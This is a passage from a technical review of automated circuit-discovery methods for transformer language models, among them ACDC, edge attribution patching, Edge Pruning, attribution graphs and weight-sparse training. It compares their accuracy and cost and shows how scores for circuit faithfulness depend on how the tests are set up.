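Suppose that heads C and D both copy the right name to the output, and that either one is enough. The numbers here are again invented. Corrupting the edge from D raises the divergence by 0.01, because C still supplies the name, so ACDC deletes that edge. Corrupting the edge from C now raises the divergence by 0.69, because nothing else supplies the name, so ACDC keeps that edge. The resulting circuit includes only C, although the model has both heads copying the name. If ACDC had tested C first, it would have kept D instead.

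Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer with two heads and an MLP that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the heads' outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP outputs 1 if either head outputs 1. ACDC found only one of the two heads.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small. They ran ACDC with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. They repeated this with a modified version that adds denoising to the usual noising test, which lets it detect both inputs when two are redundant. On IOI, pairs of 1,000-edge circuits from standard ACDC differed on about 22 more edges than pairs from the modified version, so the arbitrary choices affected a small part of the circuit.

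Those edges still matter to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour, because disabling the head that ACDC kept would leave another head doing the same job. Chen and colleagues found that removing the modified version's circuits from the model damaged performance more than removing standard circuits of the same size. In the IOI graph, the edges they classed as interchangeable came almost entirely from heads with the same role. The two kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well when run alone, so a faithfulness test would not have revealed the missing edges.

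### Tests on known circuits

Conmy and colleagues evaluated ACDC on five tasks for which a circuit was already available. Two were IOI and Greater-Than. In the third, Docstring, a small four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The last two used tiny transformers compiled from short programs, one that computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x" and one that reverses a list.

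*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* compares ACDC with two older methods, both adapted to use corrupted activations. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns by gradient descent which components to switch off, balancing accuracy against the number of components kept. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps those with the highest scores.

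For each method, the researchers varied the setting that controls the circuit's size. At every setting, they recorded the share of the known circuit's edges that the method found and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 1 for a method that can separate the two sets perfectly and about 0.5 for guessing. The researchers joined the points pessimistically, so a method with few useful settings can score well below 0.5.

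| Task | Edges in the known circuit | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Proportion (compiled) | 10 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Reverse (compiled) | 15 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

The first three rows use KL divergence. The compiled models output numbers or lists instead of probabilities, so their rows use the distance from the right answer. ACDC did best on all three language tasks. Scoring by edges puts SP and HISP at a disadvantage because they select whole components, but ACDC also led on these tasks when the researchers scored components instead. Conmy and colleagues also count the list-reversing model among ACDC's wins, but ACDC is far behind HISP on that model in their own table of areas.

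In a single run on Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all among the 262 in the manual circuit. These edges cover all five types of component in that circuit, but the run missed the other 194 edges. On IOI, a run with a threshold of 0.0575 kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit.

On Docstring, ACDC improved on the human result by finding a smaller circuit that behaved more like the full model. The original researchers had tested a set of eight heads with all their connections, 464 edges. On average, this set gave a wrong parameter name a higher logit than the right one, with a logit difference of −0.62 against 0.48 for the full model. ACDC's circuit had 98 edges, a logit difference of 0.32 and a lower KL divergence. The original researchers had also added a head later to improve performance, and a separate ACDC run showed where it fits in the circuit.

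### Induction and scrambled networks

Agreement with earlier work cannot show whether a method would succeed on a behaviour that nobody has explained. Conmy and colleagues therefore also ran a test that needs no known circuit. They studied induction, in which a model completes a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, such as continuing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The model had two layers, no MLPs and 305 edges. For each method, they plotted the number of edges it kept against the KL divergence from the full model on held-out text. Among circuits with more than about 20 edges, the best for their size all came from ACDC, though its advantage was slight.

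A small subgraph with low divergence could still be an accident of the search, because a large network contains so many subgraphs that one may happen to produce the right outputs. To check for this, the researchers scrambled the model's weights by shuffling entries within each layer's attention matrices (and, in models with MLPs, their bias terms). The scrambled network keeps many statistical properties of the original, such as the average size of its activations. But it no longer performs the task, so any circuit a method finds in it for that task is spurious.

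All three methods came much closer to the original model's behaviour in the trained network than in the scrambled one. However, SP and HISP also made progress on the scrambled network when they replaced activations with zeros, and SP made some progress with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

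### Heads that work against the behaviour

ACDC tends to miss negative heads, such as 10.7 and 11.10 in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* explains what 10.7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. Keeping only this mechanism in the head's output preserved 76.9% of its effect on web text. The head improves the model's predictions overall, and it counts as negative on IOI only because the repeated word there is the right answer.

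If the search maximises the logit difference, corrupting a negative head improves the score, so ACDC deletes the head at any threshold. Conmy and colleagues found that such runs never recovered the negative heads in IOI. Runs that used KL divergence recovered them, but only at very low thresholds. A run with a threshold of about 0.004 recovered both negative heads, and its circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that the manual study does not mention.

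The same problem could affect safety work. If a search for the components behind a harmful answer is scored by how strongly the model favours that answer, it would delete any component that makes the answer less likely. The resulting circuit would leave out a safeguard the model already has.

### Sensitivity to the set-up

The main tests used KL divergence where possible and replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues repeated the tests with each task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI, and with zeros in place of corrupted activations. ACDC's areas changed as follows.

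| Task | KL, corrupted | Task metric, corrupted | KL, zeros | Task metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Proportion (compiled) | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Reverse (compiled) | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

With the task metrics and corrupted activations, ACDC falls behind both older methods on Greater-Than and IOI. One reason is that a circuit can score higher than the full model on these metrics. Some IOI subgraphs reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The well-known 68-edge run on Greater-Than used the probability difference, the metric with which ACDC scored only 0.461 across all thresholds. That run shows ACDC's performance at a well-chosen setting rather than its typical performance.

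Choosing the threshold is also difficult. The runs that Conmy and colleagues illustrate use values from about 0.004 to 0.56, and the known circuits helped to show which results were good. Somebody studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to compare against. The order of testing also affected results on the induction task, which improved when the researchers tested the heads within each layer in ascending rather than their usual descending order.

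### Compiled models as test cases

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the compiler that produced the two compiled models. In the proportion program, an MLP first marks each "x" token with 1 and every other token with 0. At each position, an attention head then averages the marks up to and including that position. For the input a, x, b, x, the marks are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

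ACDC did poorly on both compiled models when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but it recovered their circuits perfectly when it used zeros, at every threshold above zero. Some connections in these models carry only a token's position, which is the same in every prompt, so Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted runs to detect them. Zeros avoid this problem, and they probably also suit compiled models because most of their activations are already zero, so zeroing an unused connection changes nothing. Trained models have no such neutral value, and zeros made ACDC worse on all three language tasks when the search used KL divergence.

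In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic test cases by training transformers to follow known programs. They rewarded a model when swapping one of its activations had the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program, and penalised it when swapping any other component changed the output. The resulting models have known circuits, but their weights resemble those of normally trained networks.

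On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly outperformed SP ($p \approx 0.0004$), whereas the original comparison had been much closer. ACDC was not significantly different from one of its gradient-based successors. The gradients in these models are unusually small, which may have put SP at a disadvantage. Each model is also tiny and performs a single task, so the results support ACDC on small algorithmic problems but do not show how well it would work on a large language model.

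### Problems with the human-made circuits

For the language tasks, the scores measure agreement with circuits that people found. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. The IOI study described groups of heads and the connections between the groups. To list individual edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, so some of the 1,041 edges may never have been tested individually. For Greater-Than, they included only some of the early connections that the original study allowed, because including all of them would have more than doubled the circuit. When ACDC omits an edge that is in one of these circuits, the omission may therefore be correct.

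The Docstring circuit has a more serious problem. Its discoverers had proposed its 37 edges without testing them, because they lacked software for editing individual connections. When Conmy and colleagues ran those edges alone, the average logit difference was −1.6, so the circuit usually scored a wrong parameter name above the correct one. ACDC's highest score, 0.982, therefore measures agreement with a circuit that cannot perform the task by itself. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same three human-made circuits to argue that a faster method is better overall, but warned that errors in such circuits add noise to the comparison.

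### From a diagram to an explanation

ACDC identifies which connections between components affect the behaviour, but not what information passes along them or what each component computes. A person still has to choose the prompts, metric, nodes and threshold beforehand, and interpret the resulting circuit afterwards.

In an early use of ACDC on a behaviour without a known circuit, Chris Mathwin and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small picks the pronoun after prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't". The search returned a graph in which the MLP in layer 7, at the word "is", had more incoming edges than any other node. This suggested that the model gathers information about the person's gender at a word unrelated to gender. The researchers then examined the model's attention in runs without patching and confirmed that two of the later heads in the graph attend to "is". They also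 patched individual paths to test the route through that word.

To find out when else GPT-2 Small uses the Greater-Than circuit, Hanna and colleagues had to write new kinds of prompt. The circuit also worked for price ranges, where it recovered 88.9% of the model's performance. But when they reversed the question, with prompts of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model used the same circuit and still favoured numbers above 32, which would mean the war started after it ended.

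## Faster circuit search in larger models

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) timed one ACDC search of GPT-2 Small with 200 IOI prompts at 18,783 seconds, a little over five hours, on an Nvidia H100 GPU. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.87 million edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 Small, and each run takes over 100 times as much computation. If search time grew in proportion to both, the same search would take one GPU roughly eight years. Faster methods estimate the effects of patching, learn which edges to delete all at once, or explain a single output instead of a whole task.

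### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces most of the runs with calculus. Let $L$ be the metric, seen as a function of one activation while the rest of the model processes the clean prompt. Patching measures the change in $L$ when the activation moves from its clean value $e$ to its corrupted value $e'$. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

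$$L(e') = L(e) + (e'-e)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e} + \text{terms in higher powers of } (e'-e)$$

If we drop the higher terms, the effect of the patch is approximately the change in the activation times the gradient.

Syed and colleagues applied this to every edge at once and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Because the input to a component $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, a small change to any one of them changes the input by the same amount. All edges into $v$ therefore share one gradient, and the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

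$$\text{score}(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. Suppose $z_u$ is (2, 1), $z'_u$ is (0, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 3). The score is −2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −1, so corrupting this edge should lower the metric by about 1.

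Two forward passes, one per prompt, produce all the outputs, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces all the gradients. Scoring each edge then requires only multiplying two vectors, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. With the 200 IOI prompts, this took 21 seconds.

### Where the estimate breaks

The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate as at the clean activation, but replacing a name or a year is not a small change. When Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching on the Docstring task, the correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice the exact values. For the most extreme edge, the metric rose and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so extrapolating linearly from the clean activation overestimated the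 effect.

EAP can also underestimate an edge's effect when small changes around the clean value don't affect the output. Suppose an edge carries the value 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the next component outputs the smaller of this value and 1. Corrupting the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0. But a small change at 3 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero. With KL divergence as the metric, the gradient is zero for every edge, because the divergence from the clean output is at its minimum in the clean run. EAP therefore can't use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC.

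Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the flat gradients with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps, run the model on each blend and average the gradients:

$$\text{score}(u\to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and the corrupted prompt. If the number in the example is 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 at the five blends, the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. More steps would bring the score closer to the true effect of −1. The researchers use five steps, so the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP. It works with KL divergence because most of the blends are away from the minimum.

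The repair made a large difference on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. EAP underestimated the importance of the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the behaviour depends on. When the researchers selected 100 or 200 edges by EAP score and removed the disconnected pieces, nothing remained. EAP-IG avoided this failure. Across six tasks, its scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8, more strongly than EAP's on every task. However, its total error was not consistently smaller. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching scores soon passed 80%. Even exact scores can miss redundant edges, because they come from noising one edge at a time.

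The results also depend on details that seem minor. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the names in the IOI prompts altered the circuits that EAP returned. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a test of EAP-IG on a Llama model and the Greater-Than task. Changing how the method combines scores across prompts and what it substitutes for removed activations produced a circuit whose Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) with the typical one was only 0.086.

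### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced, treats the search as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge from $j$ to $i$ gets a mask $m_{ji}$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the clean and the corrupted signal:

$$\text{input}_i = \sum_{j<i}\left(m_{ji}\,y_j + (1-m_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\right)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ in the current run and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to solve

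$$\min_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{model}}\,\|\,P_{\text{circuit}})\right]\quad\text{with at least a share } c \text{ of the edges removed}$$

A penalty gradually raises the required share during training. The masks follow a distribution that favours values of exactly 0 or 1, and the researchers round any other values at the end.

Edge Pruning trains all its masks together, so the value of keeping an edge depends on which others have been removed. ACDC decides once on each edge in a set order, and EAP scores each edge while all the others are intact. This difference probably explains why Edge Pruning's circuits can be sparser. On an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning needed 1.2% of the edges to match the faithfulness that ACDC reached with 3.2%.

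| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | Time, 400 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 40,759 s | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 43 s | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 2,931 s | 3,042 s |

Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so at this size the circuits from ACDC and EAP are worse than guessing. Edge Pruning's running time barely grows because it uses a fixed number of training steps.

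Bhaskar and colleagues then ran the method on CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With a plain instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, against 82% for the full model. With three worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, against 89.25%. The two circuits share 653 edges, which suggests that the model solves the task in much the same way with both prompts. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, partly because the method has to store every component's output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream. The researchers could interpret only a small part of the circuits.

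The circuit also depends on the training settings. Twelve runs on GPT-2 Small with different random seeds produced circuits of similar size and faithfulness, but two circuits for the same task typically had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7, so several subgraphs can evidently perform the same task. With edge masks alone, training stalled with too many edges left, so the researchers added masks that remove whole components. For CodeLlama they added a further penalty, and on the compiled list-reversing model they found it easy to penalise edges too little or too much.

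Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, put masks on nodes instead. A model has far fewer nodes than edges, so this lets them go down to single neurons. They mask whole attention and MLP blocks, heads and neurons in the same run, and switching off a block also switches off everything inside it. The training loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal L_{\text{faith}} + \mathcal L_{\text{task}}) + \lambda\sum_i \mathcal L_0(m_i)$$

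where $\mathcal L_{\text{faith}}$ is the KL divergence from the full model, $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ penalises too small a gap between the right and the wrong answer, and the last term is the expected number of nodes kept. On Greater-Than the result keeps 9 of GPT-2's 144 heads and fewer than a tenth of the neurons in the first layer of each MLP.

The second term rewards the circuit for doing the task well rather than for imitating the full model. That may be why the IOI circuit has a higher logit difference than Edge Pruning's (5.0 against 3.6) but departs further from the full model (a divergence of 0.47 against 0.17). Performance collapses once $\lambda$ passes a threshold (0.975 for GPT-2 and about 0.85 for Llama-3.2-1B), so a setting that works for one model can ruin the search in another. The method also doesn't show which of the remaining nodes exchange information.

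Fast and slower methods can work in sequence. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP to discard the least promising edges and Edge Pruning to refine the rest. The first step has to discard edges conservatively, because components that matter only in combination, such as the S-Inhibition heads in IOI, can have low scores on their own.

### Attribution graphs for a single prompt

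The preceding methods average over many prompts. They also generally treat a component as the same node at every token position, a limitation that *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identified in existing searches. A circuit for a single prompt can have separate nodes for each position and trace how the model arrived at one particular token.

Neurons make awkward nodes for this purpose because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that they train to imitate them. It consists of features, units that are active on few inputs and that people can often label by reading the text that activates them. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all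 later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k\le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{k}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstruction, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and on the order of a hundred are active at each token position.

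For a given prompt, the researchers build an attribution graph as follows:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns (the weights with which each head mixes positions) and the divisors in its normalisation layers. Hold both fixed from here on.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's features, and add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.
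3. Compute the direct effect of each active feature, token embedding and error term on every later feature and on the output logits.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

After steps 1 and 2, each feature's input depends linearly on the activations of earlier features. The edge from $s$ to $t$ has the weight $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ sums all the routes between them. The weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold, whereas EAP's scores are approximations.

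In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads through features that promote the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the heads attend, which the graph misses because it holds attention patterns fixed. An attribution graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Later work scores the interactions that set attention patterns, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues observe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that this does not usually produce simple attention circuits.

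The replacement model also misses much of the original's computation. Without error terms or frozen values, the best version for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases, excluding tokens that the original got wrong or assigned a probability above 80%. Error terms make the outputs match exactly, but only on the prompt being studied, and they have no incoming edges, so any computation that passes through them stays unexplained. Even when the outputs match, the mechanisms may differ. When the researchers perturbed features in the original model, the effects mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

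The graphs are also large. A short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the nodes to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Even then, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features to stay within memory limits.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use the model's own neurons instead of training a transcoder. They cite earlier work in which circuits of MLP neurons were about as sparse as circuits of learned features. Their method simplifies only the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged, so it has no reconstruction errors, but it too ignores how attention patterns form. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the five highest logits and keeps neurons that account for more than 0.5% of their sum.

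ADAG also automates the labelling. An algorithm groups neurons with similar inputs and effects, one language model describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's scores from the description. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", predictions from human and automatic labels correlated about equally well with the scores for input tokens (0.78 and 0.77). For effects on the output, predictions from the automatic labels correlated more strongly (0.81 against 0.65). The method ran on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

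### Training models that have simpler circuits

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the model instead of the search method. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, residual stream channel or attention head channel, and each edge is a single nonzero weight. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training text.

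One circuit closes a string with the correct quotation mark using 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the quote and copies the second's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its attention head measures nesting by averaging an open-bracket signal over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted errors on long lists, which would dilute the average. The whole model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a failure is stronger support for a circuit than reproducing correct answers, though this task is very simple.

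These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, and their circuits have not stayed interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues conclude that the approach can't fully explain frontier models. As a partial workaround, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model then made the dense model much more likely to output the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on colons at the end of a line. The researchers suggest training bridged models only on narrow behaviours that matter for safety, such as deception or refusal.

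*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

### Cost, reach and software

| Method | Nodes | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | One forward pass per edge | GPT-2 Small in the timed comparison |
| EAP, EAP-IG | Heads, MLPs; neurons in some versions | A few forward and backward passes per batch | Several billion parameters |
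| Edge Pruning | Heads, MLPs | 46 minutes for GPT-2 Small; 35 hours on 32 GPUs for the largest model | CodeLlama-13B |
| Node pruning (2025) | Blocks, heads, neurons | 6 minutes for GPT-2 Small; one 40 GB GPU for the largest model | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Attribution graphs with transcoders (2025) | Features at each position | Training up to 30 million features, then one graph per prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
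| ADAG (2026) | Neurons at each position | Gradients for each prompt, then automatic labelling | Qwen3 32B |
| Weight-sparse training (2025) | Neurons, single channels | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

Some methods reach the largest models partly by explaining less. A graph for one prompt in Qwen3 32B covers only that prompt, while the CodeLlama circuits cover thousands of expressions but represent each head as a single unit. Faster search can also use more memory. Haider and colleagues measured a peak of 73 GB for EAP, which loaded the whole dataset at once, compared with 6 GB for their own method.

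Anyone can now try most of these methods. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds attribution graphs for open-weight models. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The toolkit puts thirteen search algorithms behind a common interface, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. Seth and colleagues tested six of them, including ACDC, on models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but tested the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2.

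Seth and colleagues argue that the need for matched clean and corrupted prompts has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. CircuitKIT can generate the corrupted prompts from a user's own data. Two of its tested algorithms, IBCircuit and CD-T, don't need corrupted prompts. IBCircuit learns masks from clean prompts, while CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model.

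## Testing whether a circuit explains the behaviour

Search methods often return different circuits for the same model and task. Researchers usually judge a circuit by running it alone and comparing its output with the full model's. But a circuit can do well on this comparison and omit a second mechanism that does the same job, so researchers have added further tests.

### What a circuit can pass or fail

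Let $m(S)$ be the average task score, such as the logit difference, when the components or edges in $S$ work normally and all others carry ablated values. $E$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, $E\setminus C$ is the model without the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated.

| Property | Quantity | Value for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\dfrac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(E)-m(\varnothing)}$ | Close to 1 |
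| Sufficiency | $\dfrac{m(C)}{m(E)}$ | Close to 1 |
| Necessity | $1-\dfrac{m(E\setminus C)}{m(E)}$ | Close to 1 |
| Completeness | $\lvert m(C\setminus K)-m(E\setminus K)\rvert$ | Close to 0 for every subset $K$ of the circuit |
| Minimality | $\lvert m(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-m(C\setminus K)\rvert$ | For every part $v$, large for at least one subset $K$ that excludes $v$ |

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, −1 with everything ablated, 3 with only the circuit working and 1 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8, while sufficiency and necessity are both 0.75. Some papers instead measure faithfulness by KL divergence, or use "minimality" to mean the share of edges that the circuit keeps.

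The last two definitions come from Wang and colleagues' IOI study. Testing completeness can reveal a missing backup, such as the second of two name-copying heads when ACDC has kept only the first. If a researcher removes the first head from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails but the model still works. Testing minimality also requires the subset $K$, because removing a redundant head has little effect until its backup is removed too. Checking every subset is rarely possible, since the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets.

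A circuit can pass a necessity test because the model needs some of its edges, even if it doesn't need them all. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence. Ablating the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. However, in all but the smallest model, 52% to 79% of a circuit's edges were missing from at least one other circuit that worked equally well.

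### Causal scrubbing

Researchers who propose a circuit usually also have a hypothesis about what its parts compute, but none of these formulas tests it. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test such hypotheses. If a hypothesis implies that an activation means the same thing on two inputs, swapping the activation between them should preserve the behaviour.

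Suppose a researcher hypothesises that a network adds three numbers by first storing the sum of the first two at some location. The inputs (1, 4, 3) and (2, 3, 9) both give 5 for that sum, so copying the activation at that location from the second run into the first should leave the output at 8. If the location holds only the first number, and the second reaches the output by another route, the network will output 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 and the hypothesis fails. The researcher can also replace activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with those from any input. An interchange intervention, by contrast, copies the activation from an input with a different sum and tests whether the output changes as predicted.

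The full procedure makes many such swaps in one run and treats every path from input to output separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. A pass also means little if the hypothesis permits few swaps. For example, the hypothesis that every activation matters and no two inputs are equivalent will pass without explaining anything.

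### How the score depends on the test

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with their averages and distinguished between token positions. In 2024, Miller and colleagues reran the test with variations that seemed just as reasonable. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score, and the median rose well above 100% in the version they thought best represented the original hypothesis. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, as did using activations from another prompt instead of averages. Some variants gave scores below zero.

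With this measure, a score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right name. A negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name.

The score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent,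 which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while failing to match it on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that part of this sensitivity is unavoidable, because the ablation helps to define the task. Replacing activations with averages over similar prompts preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to choose the right one. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must also include whatever determines that a name is needed. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

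The problem persists in newer models. Seth and colleagues scored an IOI circuit in Google's Gemma-2-2B at 1.00 when the rest of the model received activations from corrupted prompts, and at 0.24 when it received zeros. Their toolkit reports both scores and marks a score as invalid when its denominator is too close to zero. It can clip scores to between 0 and 1, and Barez and colleagues cite a newer metric that always stays in that range. Clipping makes scores easier to compare, but it hides overshooting, because a circuit that scores 1.5 then looks the same as one that scores 1.

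Researchers must also choose whether to test only the selected edges or to keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. The second option restores connections that are not part of the proposed circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on small sets of edges that recurred across their circuits. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 0.12 with the selected edges alone and about 0.97 with all the outgoing edges.

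### The claim that circuits explain 60 to 80 percent

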